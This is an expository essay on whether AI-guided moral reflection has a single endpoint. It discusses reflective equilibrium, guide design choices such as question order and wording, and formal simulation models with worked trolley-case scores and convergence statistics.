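# Path dependence and multiple endpoints in AI-guided moral reflection

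## What AI-guided moral reflection is, and what a single endpoint would mean

In AI-guided moral reflection, a person talks with an AI system about their moral views, and the system helps them make those views consistent. The system, or guide, asks what the person thinks about particular cases, proposes general principles that might cover them, and points out where the person's judgments conflict. The person then revises or gives up a judgment or principle, and the conversation continues. The endpoint is the set of judgments and principles the person holds when the conversation ends. Nobody yet knows how much a person's endpoint depends on the course the conversation takes.

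In an invented case, Ana's father has dementia and lives in a care home. Every evening he asks where his wife is, and a carer tells him that she is on her way, though she died six years ago. Ana tells the guide that the carer does nothing wrong. She also says that it is wrong to lie to adults to spare them grief, and that people owe her father the same honesty as any other adult. The guide answers that these three judgments cannot all be true, because if the second and third are, the carer is doing wrong. Then it asks whether her father can still make any use of the truth. Ana thinks about how he would have to hear of the death afresh each night, and resolves the conflict by deciding that people do not owe him quite the same honesty after all.

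Any two of Ana's three judgments are consistent with each other, so she could resolve the conflict by giving up any one of them, and logic doesn't favor any of these choices. Suppose the guide had first asked whether she would want her own doctor to tell her kind lies once she was old and confused. She might have firmly said no, kept her belief in equal honesty, and concluded that the carer is wrong. If the guide had first asked about comforting a dying friend, she might have given up the general ban on kind lies instead. Or perhaps the first question makes no lasting difference, because both cases would have come up eventually and led her to the same conclusion.

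People already work through moral dilemmas with chatbots. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes some users who found that this helped them step back from an immediate emotional reaction, and others who doubted that AI should have any part in shaping moral beliefs.

### Reflective equilibrium

Ana is looking for what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which her judgments about cases and her general principles fit together after she has adjusted each to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, seeking this state is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

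The idea came from logic. In his lecture *The New Riddle of Induction*, Nelson Goodman argued that rules of inference and particular inferences justify each other. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. Goodman granted that this is a circle but called it a "virtuous" one, because agreement between the two is all the justification that either needs. On this account, when a rule and an inference conflict, we keep the one we are less willing to give up. That works well when we are much more attached to one than the other, but it gives no guidance to someone like Ana, who is about equally attached to everything in the conflict. Goodman also remarked in passing that there may be "alternative sets of equally valid rules", which already allows for more than one endpoint.

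*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971) applied the method to justice. Rawls starts from "considered judgments", which a person makes in conditions that favor good judgment. The person can leave out judgments made with hesitation, while upset or frightened, or with something to gain. By that test Ana's view of the carer may not qualify, since she is probably upset when she gives it. Other judgments, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, are firm enough to serve as "provisional fixed points", though even these remain open to revision. The person then goes back and forth, changing the theory or withdrawing a judgment, until the theory and the judgments match.

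How much a person's views change depends on what they consider. In narrow reflection, they consider only principles that roughly match what they already think, and the process smooths out irregularities in their views. In wide reflection, they consider every principle they might plausibly come to accept and all the relevant philosophical arguments, so their views may shift radically. Narrow reflection might leave Ana with a rule about honesty and an exception for dementia. In wide reflection, she would also consider the view that lies are wrong only when they do harm, the view that they are always wrong, and what psychologists know about how people with dementia experience grief.

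Rawls thought that moral philosophy should care about the wide version of reflective equilibrium. This version contains far more material, which Ana has to consider in some order, and each argument could change her views in different ways. She could therefore reach different endpoints, even though a method that leaves less out may seem more likely to lead to a single one.

The term "reflective equilibrium" has two meanings, and confusing them leads to mistakes in arguments about convergence. It can mean a provisional state of coherence, which Rawls called "not necessarily stable" because a new case or argument can upset it. It can also mean the final state a person would be in after considering every argument, when nothing could change their mind any further. Rawls doubted that anyone can reach this final state, and even that "all relevant arguments" is a well-defined collection. If Ana reflects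 widely but stops before considering every argument, she reaches only a provisional equilibrium.

Rawls asked whether the ideal state exists, whether it is unique and whether a person could reach it. He suggested that the starting judgments, or "the course of reflection itself", might affect where a person ends up. He then dropped these questions as "far beyond our reach". They are somewhat easier to study today, because philosophers have built a formal model of the procedure and can run it on a computer.

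Ana could finish one evening in any of three positions, so provisional endpoints can differ, which hardly anyone would deny. Her final endpoints might still be the same, because later arguments could lead her to the same view from all three. Similarly, two conversations that stop at the same view might have diverged on the next question, so their agreement doesn't show that they share a final endpoint. Ana might also never reach a final state, because she could keep returning to old arguments and changing her mind forever. Any real session with a guide yields a provisional endpoint, so inferring the final state from it requires a separate argument.

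### What the guide does, and where choices enter

A guided reflection starts by drawing out the person's judgments. One example is CONSIDER, a web-based prototype from the University of Oxford for topics on which people disagree bitterly, such as abortion, immigration and war. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The user picks a topic from a fixed list and narrows it to something concrete. An AI agent then asks for the user's core belief in their own words, the reasons behind it and how strongly they hold it. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects.

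By this point, somebody has chosen what is on the list, which follow-up questions to ask, when to stop asking, and how to word the summary. The wording may matter most. Ana might confirm either a summary in which the carer "lies to" her father or one in which the carer "goes along with" him. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues themselves warn that people who use the system repeatedly may adopt its framing and vocabulary in place of their own, and they regard the confirmation step as only a partial check.

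Next the guide proposes a principle, though several will usually fit the same judgments. "We owe the truth to people who can use it" fits what Ana now thinks about the carer, and so does "Kindness outranks honesty when the truth would do no good". But the two support different judgments about a clear-headed man with a week to live, who could use the truth but might only suffer from it. If Ana hears just one of them, she may well adopt it and judge the dying man accordingly, without noticing that she had a choice. The number of principles the guide shows her, and how much they differ from what she already thinks, also determines whether her reflection is narrow or wide.

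Then the guide raises a conflict. Someone with thirty recorded judgments may have half a dozen inconsistencies among them, and the guide has to begin with one. In CONSIDER, the challenge comes from outside the user's views. One agent writes a profile of an opponent, with core values, commitments the opponent will not trade away and a main reason for rejecting the user's position, and another agent argues from that profile. The first agent writes the profile before the argument begins so that the opposing view does not drift toward the user's phrasing. This removes one way early remarks can steer later ones, but a different profile would still have led to a different conversation.

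Once the conflict has been identified, the guide can offer repairs. It might list all three of Ana's options or only one, or ask an open question and wait. It can also suggest a distinction she hadn't thought of, such as that between telling a lie and failing to correct a mistake. Somebody also chooses the guide's manner. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compares personas for AI moral assistants. The Socratic persona did well on the rational measures but lacked emotional attunement, and the paper recommends using it only when users explicitly ask to explore their values.

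A guide could end the conversation when it finds no more conflicts, but a stopping rule need not depend on coherence. In the script printed in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the chatbot sums up an event neutrally and asks the user to restate it, offers a small topic for discussion, summarizes where the two of them agree and differ, and poses an open question. It repeats these steps until the user leaves or the platform times out, so the endpoint is wherever the person had got to by then.

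Some tools, by contrast, always produce one answer. In *Doing Ethics with AI* (2026), Ghose, Rasaee and colleagues present what they call a collective form of reflective equilibrium for choosing public policies. The procedure gathers candidate policies from public preferences, expert judgments and ethical frameworks, scores how well each pair of candidates agrees, and selects the policy with the highest total. Because it serves groups, it doesn't test how one person's reflection works. But it does show that a single output is poor evidence of a single equilibrium, because a rule that takes the top score selects one policy even when another scores almost as high.

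CONSIDER has the more modest aim of helping users understand their own values better by arguing with a serious opponent. Its designers do not treat convergence as success, because several coherent moral outlooks support opposite conclusions on these topics. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, but its effect on users' views remains untested.

### Three kinds of dependence

Starting-point dependence means that different starting judgments can lead to different endpoints. If Ana had begun with no objection to kind lies, she would have had no conflict to repair and might have reached a different endpoint.

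In path dependence, by contrast, the starting judgments are the same, but the endpoints differ because the steps in between differ. The AI might ask a different question first, use different wording, or offer a different principle. Ana's three possible evenings are an example, provided that she would have answered as the story supposes.

Run-to-run variation is the difference between repeated runs of the same process with nothing deliberately changed. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a guide with identical instructions might start with the doctor on Monday and the father on Tuesday. If Ana reaches different endpoints as a result, her reflection is path dependent, and the path was random. People also vary from day to day. A researcher comparing two question orders therefore needs to know how much endpoints vary when the order is fixed, to avoid mistaking that variation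 for an effect of order.

Even at the first question, a person's starting point can be hard to separate from the path the guide takes. A guide that asks about doctors will draw out different judgments from one that asks about carers. If Ana already held all of those judgments, her starting point was the same in both conversations and only the path differed. But she may have had no view about doctors until the guide asked, and then the question helped form the judgment it was meant to record. It is hard to say how many of a person's moral judgments are formed this way, but the more there are, the less sense it makes to speak of a fixed starting point that the guide merely uncovers.

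A single endpoint, in the strict sense, would mean that every reasonable order, wording and choice of repair leads a person to the same judgments and principles. For many purposes, it would be enough for the judgments to match. Two routes might lead Ana to the same verdict on every case but to different principles for explaining those verdicts, and someone who saw only what she did would notice no difference.

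### Convergence within one person and between people

So far the question has been whether one person's reflection would have a single endpoint. A separate and more familiar question is whether different people would reach the same endpoint. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) illustrates both with the question of whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different value systems may disagree, which is a failure of convergence between persons. But Carlsmith adds that there may be several ways of extending and refining the concepts within one value system, and that these too could lead to different verdicts, so a single person could reach either answer.

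Rawls set aside the comparison between persons and, for the purposes of his book, counted only the views of the author and the reader. Critics have since pressed both points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two complaints concerning a single person. The first is that people change their minds over time even when the relevant facts stay the same. The second is that a person's judgments and principles may fit together in more than one combination at the same time. Someone whose views change over time could still be slowly approaching a single endpoint. Waiting is less likely to resolve the second complaint, though further argument might still eliminate all the combinations but one.

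Agreement among everybody requires that each person have a single endpoint. If Ana could end in either of two places, then two people who start exactly as she does could end in different places. But single endpoints don't guarantee agreement, since each person's endpoint could be different.

Convergence within a person matters most for idealized values, which are what someone would value after reflecting with more information, more time and fewer inconsistencies. An essay from Forethought notes that on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what we would want if we were ideally reflective. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. Any such proposal needs an idealization procedure, a specified process of reflection whose output counts as the person's idealized values. Whether that output deserves any authority is in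 dispute.

This idea is compatible with disagreement between people. If Ana and her brother reflect as well as anyone could and still differ about the carer, each has idealized values, and the conflict between them is an old political problem. But if Ana alone could reach three different endpoints, "what Ana would value on reflection" no longer refers to a single set of values. The guide's first question would then help determine which of her possible idealized values she reached, and she would have no way of seeing the others because she has only one conversation.

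## How a formal model of reflective equilibrium can stop in more than one place

Ana cannot rerun her conversation to see where a different first question would have led, but a computer can rerun a reflection whose steps are exactly specified. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) specifies the steps of narrow reflection, which leaves wider philosophical arguments aside. The model can stop in different places even when the starting judgments stay the same, and because every step is explicit, it is possible to work out why.

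### Judgments, theories and a score

The model starts from a sentence pool, a fixed list of sentences about a topic together with their negations. A fixed set of valid arguments records which sentences follow from which. The person's commitments, C, are the sentences they accept at a given moment, and C0 stands for their starting judgments. They may accept neither a sentence nor its negation. They never accept both, but their commitments can still conflict because of what follows from them, as Ana's three judgments do.

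A theory, T, is also a set of sentences from the pool, and these sentences are its principles. Unlike the commitments, a theory has to be fully consistent. Its content is everything that follows from it.

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) gives a small example with four sentences from the debate about trolley cases. The short names are added here.

- Judge: a judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
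- Bystander: a bystander at a switch may divert a runaway trolley so that one workman dies instead of five.
- Bridge: a bystander on a bridge must not shove a fat man in front of the trolley to save five workmen.
- Let Die: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

The person starts out accepting Judge, Bystander and Bridge. Let Die would explain Judge and Bridge, since it implies both, but it also implies that Bystander is false. So the person can't adopt this neat principle and keep all three judgments.

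To settle such conflicts, the model gives each pair of commitments and theory a score, which Beisbart and colleagues call the achievement function:

Z = (αA × account) + (αS × systematicity) + (αF × faithfulness)

None of the three measures can exceed 1. The weights αA, αS and αF are not negative and add up to 1.

Account measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments:

A(C,T) = 1 − (D/n)²

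Here n is the size of the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one, and D is the total penalty for mismatches. The penalty is 1 for each commitment the theory contradicts, 1 for each it fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence it implies but the person has not accepted.

Systematicity rewards a theory that gets a lot out of a few principles:

S(T) = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)²

where p is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences in the theory's content. An empty theory scores 0. A theory with only one principle scores a perfect 1, however little follows from it.

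Faithfulness measures how much of the starting point survives:

F(C|C0) = 1 − (D0/n)²

where D0 counts the starting judgments that the person now rejects or has dropped. Taking on new judgments costs nothing.

Because the formula squares the total mismatch, each additional mismatch lowers the score for account by more than the one before. In a pool of four sentences, the first full mismatch lowers the score by 1/16 and the second by another 3/16.

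### How the process runs and where it stops

The model first holds the person's commitments fixed, compares every consistent theory that the pool allows, and adopts the one with the highest Z. It then holds that theory fixed, compares every possible set of commitments, and again adopts the best. In either step, the model keeps the current theory or set of commitments if it is among the best, and otherwise picks at random among any that tie for best. The two steps alternate until a full round changes nothing.

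Unlike Ana, the person in the model must eventually stop changing their mind. Every change raises Z, so the process can never return to a state it has left, and a finite pool allows only finitely many states.

The process stops at a fixed point, which need not be a global optimum. A global optimum is a state with the highest Z possible given the starting judgments and the weights. Even there, the theory and commitments may differ slightly, because Z balances how well they match against other criteria. Beisbart and colleagues therefore reserve the term "full RE state" for a global optimum in which the commitments are exactly the theory's content.

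### What happens to the bystander

Freivogel runs the trolley example with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. He reports that the person ends up with Let Die as their theory and gives up Bystander.

At the start there is no theory, so all three judgments go unexplained. That makes D = 3 and account 1 − (3/4)² = 0.4375. Systematicity is 0 and faithfulness is 1:

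Z = 0.55 × 0.4375 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.341

Let Die, taken as the sole principle, contradicts Bystander (a penalty of 1) and adds one sentence the person has not accepted, Let Die itself (a penalty of 0.3). Account is 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894, systematicity is 1, and Z rises to 0.942. The theory with the next-highest Z lists the three starting judgments as three principles. Its account is nearly perfect, at 0.994, but its systematicity is only 0.75, so its Z is 0.909.

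Now the commitments have to adjust. If the person accepts Let Die and also holds on to Bystander, Z is 0.966. If they accept everything that Let Die implies, including that the bystander must not divert the trolley, account becomes perfect and faithfulness slips to 0.9375:

Z = 0.55 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.9375 = 0.994

Nothing scores higher, so the process stops in a full equilibrium state. Rejecting Bystander lowered the total by only 0.006, because faithfulness has little weight.

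Suppose we now move most of the weight on systematicity to faithfulness, which gives (0.55, 0.05, 0.40). In the first step, the listing theory now scores 0.984 and Let Die scores 0.942. The person adopts the listing theory, adds the one thing that follows from it (that Let Die is false), and stops with Z = 0.9875. They still think that the bystander may divert the trolley. Without that judgment, the endpoint would score 0.975 under these weights. The endpoint they reach is also a full equilibrium state, so two people with the same starting judgments but different weights can both reach full equilibrium and disagree about whether the bystander may divert the trolley.

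In the first step, the choice is always between these two theories, because each of the others scores no higher than one of them on either account or systematicity, and lower on at least one of those measures. Let Die scores 0.25 higher on systematicity and 0.10 lower on account, so it is chosen whenever αS is more than two fifths of αA.

Freivogel repeats his simulations with four other sets of weights to check that the results are robust. Applying all five sets to the trolley example gives the following endpoints.

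| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | May the bystander divert the trolley? | Z where the process stops | Highest Z of any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | No | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | No | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | Yes | 0.950 | 0.994 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | Yes | 0.950 | 0.984 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | Yes | 0.975 | 0.975 |

The judgment survives under three of the five weightings. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because each row uses a different measure. A researcher working with the model thought these weights reasonable enough to test; they are not extreme values picked to break it. In Freivogel's checks, averages over thousands of random cases hold up fairly well, but that is little help to someone deciding what to think about the bystander.

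In the third and fourth rows, the process stops short of the best state. In the fourth, the person has the listing theory and all three judgments, and Z is 0.950. A state with Let Die and without Bystander would score 0.984, but reaching it requires changing the theory and the commitments together. Changing only the theory lowers Z to 0.863, and changing only the commitments lowers it to 0.797. The process makes only one of these kinds of change at a time, so it stops at 0.950.

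A global optimum can also fail to be an equilibrium. With weights of (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), the person adopts Let Die but keeps Bystander, because abandoning a starting judgment now lowers Z more than a mismatch with the theory does. They finish with two commitments that contradict each other, yet no other state has a higher Z. When faithfulness has more weight than account, it seems wrong to call the endpoint a reflective equilibrium.

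### Ties

Even with the weights fixed, ties can lead to different endpoints. Beisbart and colleagues give an example with seven abstract sentences. The first, s1, implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6. The second, s2, implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. The person starts out accepting s3 to s7. s1 and s2 each imply three of these five sentences and contradict one, so they fit the starting commitments equally well, but they are incompatible with each other.

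In the first step, two theories tie for best. One consists of s1 and s7, and the other of s2 and s3. rethon, a Python program that implements the model, can follow both branches instead of choosing one at random. In each branch, the person first adopts the two-principle theory and everything that follows from it, then drops the second principle because it doesn't add enough to justify the loss of simplicity. One branch ends with s1 as the only principle and the other with s2. Both endpoints are full equilibrium states, with the same Z of 0.992. s5 is the only sentence the person accepts at both endpoints, and the endpoints contradict each other on four of the seven sentences. A small change removes the tie. If the person starts by rejecting s6 instead of accepting it, every run ends with s1.

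Ana's case is also a tie. Her pool consists of her three judgments about kind lies, equal honesty and the carer. Any two of them imply that the third is false, so a theory made up of any two scores the same. With weights of (0.55, 0.20, 0.25), each pair scores 0.917 in the first step, and the model picks one at random. Ana then rejects the judgment that was left out and stops at 0.950. There are three full equilibrium states, one for each judgment she might give up, and further adjustment would not move her from one to another.

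A random tie-break can also leave the person short of the best result. In the trolley example, weights of (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) make Let Die and the listing theory tie in the first step. If the coin toss selects Let Die, the person gives up Bystander and stops at 0.981. If it selects the listing theory, they keep Bystander and stop at 0.950. Both are fixed points, but only the first is a global optimum.

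Differences that come from ties are run-to-run variation, and so a random form of path dependence.

Exact ties in tiny pools probably understate how often a reflection could go either way. Such ties arise partly because the model treats every commitment as equally firm. Goodman advised keeping whatever we are less willing to give up, and Beisbart and colleagues say that weights on individual commitments would be easy to add. If Ana were even slightly surer about the carer than about the rest, such a weight could break her tie. But nobody can measure Ana's confidence to three decimal places. If two repairs score 0.950 and 0.949, she and her guide cannot tell which is better, and whichever comes up first may well win. Freivogel also expects realistic topics to produce more ties than his examples, because they involve many more sentences.

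Freivogel remarks in a footnote that ties are the only source of path dependence in the model. At each step, the model evaluates all the candidate theories, or all the candidate sets of commitments, at once. It never changes a person's judgments one by one, so the result can't depend on the order of the changes. Without ties, the same starting judgments and weights always lead to the same endpoint.

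That is true of the model as Freivogel runs it, but only because the order of the steps is fixed. The model always chooses a theory first, and always from the full range. If a guide instead started by proposing Let Die, and the person adjusted their judgments to it before looking at any alternative, they could stop somewhere else, even without a tie. With weights of (0.55, 0.20, 0.25), they would give up Bystander and stop at a score of 0.984. If they had chosen their own first theory, they would have kept Bystander and stopped at 0.950. The guide's suggestion leads to the higher score in this case, but with weights of (0.55, 0.05, 0.40) the same suggestion would leave the person stuck at 0.975 when 0.9875 was available.

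### Who chooses the weights

Somebody has to choose the weights before a reflection begins, whereas ties arise during it. Beisbart and colleagues describe several ways to choose the weights but leave open which is right. One narrow range of weights may be part of what reflective equilibrium means, and philosophers could look for it by checking which weights give plausible results. The right weights may instead depend on the topic. Or each person may be allowed to set their own, in which case the method gives little specific advice and "may consequently seem quite arbitrary".

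The weights used in the existing simulations do not settle it either. Freivogel found his main set by searching for weights with which the process often reaches full equilibrium states. This makes sense for studying the best results the method can produce, but it gives Ana no reason to care more about simplicity than about her starting judgments.

The weights don't have to be exact, though. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if two sets of weights produce the same global optima from the same starting judgments, every mixture of the two sets produces those optima too. In the trolley example, small changes in the weights make no difference to the bystander unless they cross a boundary, such as the one where αS is two fifths of αA. Someone who knew roughly how much they valued simplicity could often be confident of the result.

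People rarely know how much weight they give to faithfulness to their initial judgments. A philosopher who rejects a tidy theory because of one stubborn counterexample acts as if faithfulness had a lot of weight, and one who accepts an ugly implication to keep a simple principle acts as if it had little. Both are respectable ways of doing moral philosophy. An AI guide would also have to lean one way or the other, even if nobody gave it a numerical weight, because when it meets a counterexample it has to question either the principle or the judgment.

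Endpoints that come from different weights are also harder to dismiss than those that come from a coin toss. When Ana breaks a tie by coin toss, she can see that she had no more reason to go one way than the other. Someone who gives up Bystander because they highly value simple principles has a reason for doing so, and would say that the person who keeps it is reflecting badly.

### Searching only nearby

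No real person could compare every candidate at once. A person can accept, reject or stay silent on each sentence, so a pool of n sentences allows 3^n sets of commitments. That makes 81 sets for the trolley example and roughly 850 billion for a fuller reconstruction of the trolley debate, which has 25 sentences.

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) therefore test variants that search locally. In each step the person may change their attitude to at most one sentence, so they compare only 2n + 1 candidates, or 51 for the pool of 25. Freivogel and Cacean picture all possible states as squares on a chessboard, with a row for each set of commitments and a column for each theory. An ideal reasoner searches the whole board. The original model searches one full row or column at a time, and the local variants search only the squares next to the current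 one.

In the trolley example, the narrower view can leave a person short of full equilibrium. With the original weights of (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), a person who begins with the listing theory first adds the rejection of Let Die. They then drop either Judge or Bridge, which are tied, because the theory is simpler with one principle fewer, and soon afterwards they stop accepting the corresponding judgment. The same then happens to the other principle and its judgment. They finish with Bystander as their only principle, the rejection of Let Die as its only consequence, and no view on whether a judge may frame an innocent person. Each step raises Z, which ends at 0.975. The person can't reach the full equilibrium state, where Z is 0.994, because any single change from here would lower Z.

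If the person begins with Let Die instead, local search takes them to that full equilibrium state in two changes, first rejecting Bystander and then accepting Let Die as a commitment. The two runs differ only in the first theory. They have the same starting judgments and weights, and the one tie along the way doesn't affect where either run ends.

The result of the first run is partly due to the formula for systematicity, which gives any single principle the maximum score. Freivogel and Cacean acknowledge this and test several replacements, but none meets all of their criteria. Local search also did worse over a large set of random examples, where 33 percent of the fixed points it reached were global optima, compared with 76 percent for the original model. It ran into more ties as well. With weights of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the original model averaged about two branches and two different endpoints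 per example, while the local variant averaged 26 branches and six endpoints. Many of those branches later merged, so the choice made at a tie often didn't affect the endpoint.

Freivogel and Cacean also replace the squares in the formulas with plain proportions because, as they say in their *Introduction*, the squared form has no particular motivation. With weights of (0.55, 0.25, 0.20), the person in the trolley example gives up Bystander under the squared formulas but keeps it under the plain ones, even when the search covers every candidate.

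A person talking with a guide is much closer to the local variants than to the original model, since they consider a few options at once and usually make one change at a time. In their *Summary*, Freivogel and Cacean warn that such a search may miss sensible revisions when an argument has more than one premise, and suggest letting the model backtrack out of dead ends. Freivogel's reason for thinking that order cannot matter doesn't apply when changes are made one at a time.

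## How much the endpoint depends on the starting judgments

Critics of reflective equilibrium have mostly worried that people who begin with different judgments will probably still disagree at the end, since the method lets them keep most of what they began with. Freivogel traces this objection from the philosopher Peter Singer, who raised it against Rawls in 1974, through Richard Brandt to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. Brandt's concern is practical. If two people can each reach equilibrium and still disagree, the method gives them no way to settle the disagreement. Kelly and McGrath's concern is justification. They grant, for the sake of argument, that one person with one starting point will reach one endpoint, but they deny that people with different starting points will all reach the same one. If a method can lead to such different results, it looks too weak to justify any of them. The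 most extreme version of the objection is that "anything goes", meaning that for any moral view, however odd, some starting point leads to it.

*Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel 2023) separates this objection from the complaint that reflection changes people's views too little, which is easy to confuse with it. The trolley example, in which three people all use the weights (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), shows why the two should be treated separately.

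- Ben starts where the person in the earlier example did, with Judge, Bystander and Bridge, so he adopts Let Die and gives up Bystander.
- Carla accepts Judge and Bridge and has no view about the bystander. Let Die explains both her judgments with one principle, so she adopts it too, along with its consequence that the bystander must not divert the trolley.
- Dev accepts only Bystander. He makes that judgment his one principle and adds what follows from it, that Let Die is false.

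All three finish in full equilibrium. Ben and Carla start with different judgments but end with identical ones. Ben and Dev start with no disagreement, since Ben accepts every judgment Dev does. Yet they end up contradicting each other about the bystander and about Let Die, even though Ben gives up only one judgment along the way and Dev gives up none.

### Pairs of random starts

Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments to find out how often people end up like Ben and Carla, and how often like Ben and Dev. Each set has a pool of seven sentences with no content and five to eight valid arguments, each with one or two premises. For each set, he drew two random sets of starting judgments, each with at least three sentences, and ran the model from both, for a total of 26,000 starts. The two runs in a pair use the same arguments and weights, so their endpoints can differ only because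 of their starting judgments or random tie-breaking.

He counted only full equilibrium states, and 13,621 of the starts, just over half, reached at least one. Of these, 10,440 (77 percent) led to exactly one. For the other 23 percent, the same starting judgments led to different full equilibria because of ties.

The best measure of how much the endpoint depends on the start comes from the 2,444 pairs in which each start led to exactly one full equilibrium. The two endpoints were identical in 648 of these pairs (27 percent). Ties cannot explain why the other pairs differed, because each start had only one full equilibrium to reach. The 27 percent depends on how alike the starts were. Freivogel chose his pairs so that small and large initial differences were about equally common, and endpoints would presumably match more often for very similar starts and less often for opposite ones.

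Requiring identical endpoints is a strict test, so he also checked whether the two endpoints were compatible, meaning that one person could hold both without contradiction. Only 7 percent of the pairs had compatible starting judgments, while 31 percent had compatible endpoints. Most pairs that started out compatible stayed so, but 17 percent of them became incompatible, as Ben and Dev did. This happens when the only theories that would cover both people's judgments are very untidy. Each person then picks a neater theory, and the two conflict.

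The rise in compatible pairs from 7 to 31 percent makes the movement toward agreement look larger than it was. A set of judgments that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with every other set. Many random sets contradict themselves, but nobody's views do in full equilibrium. Some of the rise therefore comes from people removing contradictions within their own views, which they could do without moving closer to each other. At the end, 69 percent of the pairs were still incompatible.

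Freivogel also scored the similarity of each pair's views from 0 to 1, counting a contradiction twice as heavily as a sentence on which only one of the two had a view. Reflection in the model raised average similarity from 0.46 to 0.57. Pairs that started closer together tended to finish closer together, so someone who knew where two people began could still make a fair guess at how far apart they would end.

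He repeated the analysis with four other sets of weights. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which he tried every possible start.

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | One start leads to a single endpoint | Two starts lead to the same endpoint | Compatible pairs, start and end | Different endpoints from all possible starts (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
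| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5%, 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13%, 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |

The weights strongly affect how often two starting points lead to the same endpoint, but make little difference to how often one starting point leads to a single endpoint. When systematicity stays at 0.20 and faithfulness rises from 0.10 to 0.25, agreement between starting points falls from 31 to 24 percent, and it is lowest where faithfulness has the most weight. Singer's objection is therefore about right for people who are very loyal to their first judgments. Freivogel thinks critics overlook systematicity, which limits everyone to a few neat theories. His highest setting for systematicity produces by far the most compatible endpoints, but at lower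 settings its effect on how often endpoints are identical is uneven.

### Every possible start

To test the charge that anything goes, Freivogel ran the model from every possible starting point for each of 30 sets of arguments. Seven sentences allow 3^7 − 1 = 2,186 starting points, excluding the one with no views at all. In the median case, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but together they led to only 22 different equilibria.

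About 870 starting points led to only 22 endpoints, so reflection rules out a great deal. But the small number mostly reflects how few simple theories there are. Each theory allows at most one full equilibrium, the score favors theories with few principles, and seven sentences and their negations allow at most fourteen theories with a single principle. Two people who begin far apart can still easily end up with different theories.

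In all 30 sets of arguments, every sentence appeared in at least one endpoint, and so did its negation. So for any question, some starting judgments led to yes and others to no. This variation came almost entirely from the choice of starting judgments. Only 8 of the 30,879 individual runs examined led from a single start to several endpoints that together included every sentence and its negation.

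Real people don't start from every possible position. Nearly everyone starts out judging religious intolerance unjust, and if nobody starts from the positions that lead to the opposite view, those positions matter little. But a real topic has far more than seven sentences. Freivogel mentions a careful reconstruction of the argument for a precautionary principle that needs more than a hundred, and the additional ties would probably produce more endpoints. Real arguments are also not random, and it is hard to say in which direction that would change the results.

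He counted only full equilibria, which removed 12,379 of the 26,000 starts from the comparison of pairs. This is fair for his purpose, because a defender of the method doesn't have to defend the results of people who stopped before finishing. But a person who talks with a guide for an evening may well stop early, and the figures don't show where such people end up.

### Agents who take one case at a time

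Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulate agents who deal with each case as they meet it and then move on, as people usually do.

A case in the model is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features in which another case can differ and still fall under the rule. Each agent starts with a rule and goes through the cases in turn. Some cases come with an intuition to accept or reject them. If a case has no intuition, or its intuition agrees with the rule, the agent files the case as accepted or rejected. If the intuition and the rule conflict, the agent can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case. A postponed case has lost its intuition by the time it comes back, and agents never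 reopen a filed case, so every agent always finishes with all the cases sorted and a rule that fits them.

An example with four features shows how two identical agents can come to disagree. Suppose the central case is YYYN, and the rule covers any case that differs from it in at most one feature. Both agents then meet NYYY, which intuitively belongs under the rule but differs from the central case in two features. An agent can include it by changing one feature of the central case, making it either NYYN or YYYY. Each of the resulting rules covers five cases, but they share only two, so if the agents choose differently, they will disagree about six of the sixteen possible cases.

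Baumgaertner and Lassiter put ten agents in a community and varied what they had in common: the starting rule, the preferred kind of repair, a ranking of which features matter most, the order of the cases, the number of intuitions and the intuitions themselves. When the agents shared little, they reached nearly ten different equilibria. The starting rule mattered a great deal. Averaged over the other settings, the best result for communities with different starting rules was worse than the worst result for communities that shared one.

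Agents who started from the same rule still drifted apart, and more so when they had more intuitions. Each intuition is another chance of a conflict with the rule, and at each conflict the agents may choose different repairs. Communities did well when the agents shared the starting rule, the preferred repair, the ranking of features, the number of intuitions and the order of cases, and mostly stuck to one kind of repair. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider it very unlikely that real people would have all this in common.

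They also tried giving the intuitions a pattern, so that only cases with a certain feature seemed acceptable. This helped when 2 percent of cases came with an intuition, but the benefit had disappeared by 10 percent. With 32 cases, 2 percent is about one intuition or none, so the agents have almost nothing to reflect on.

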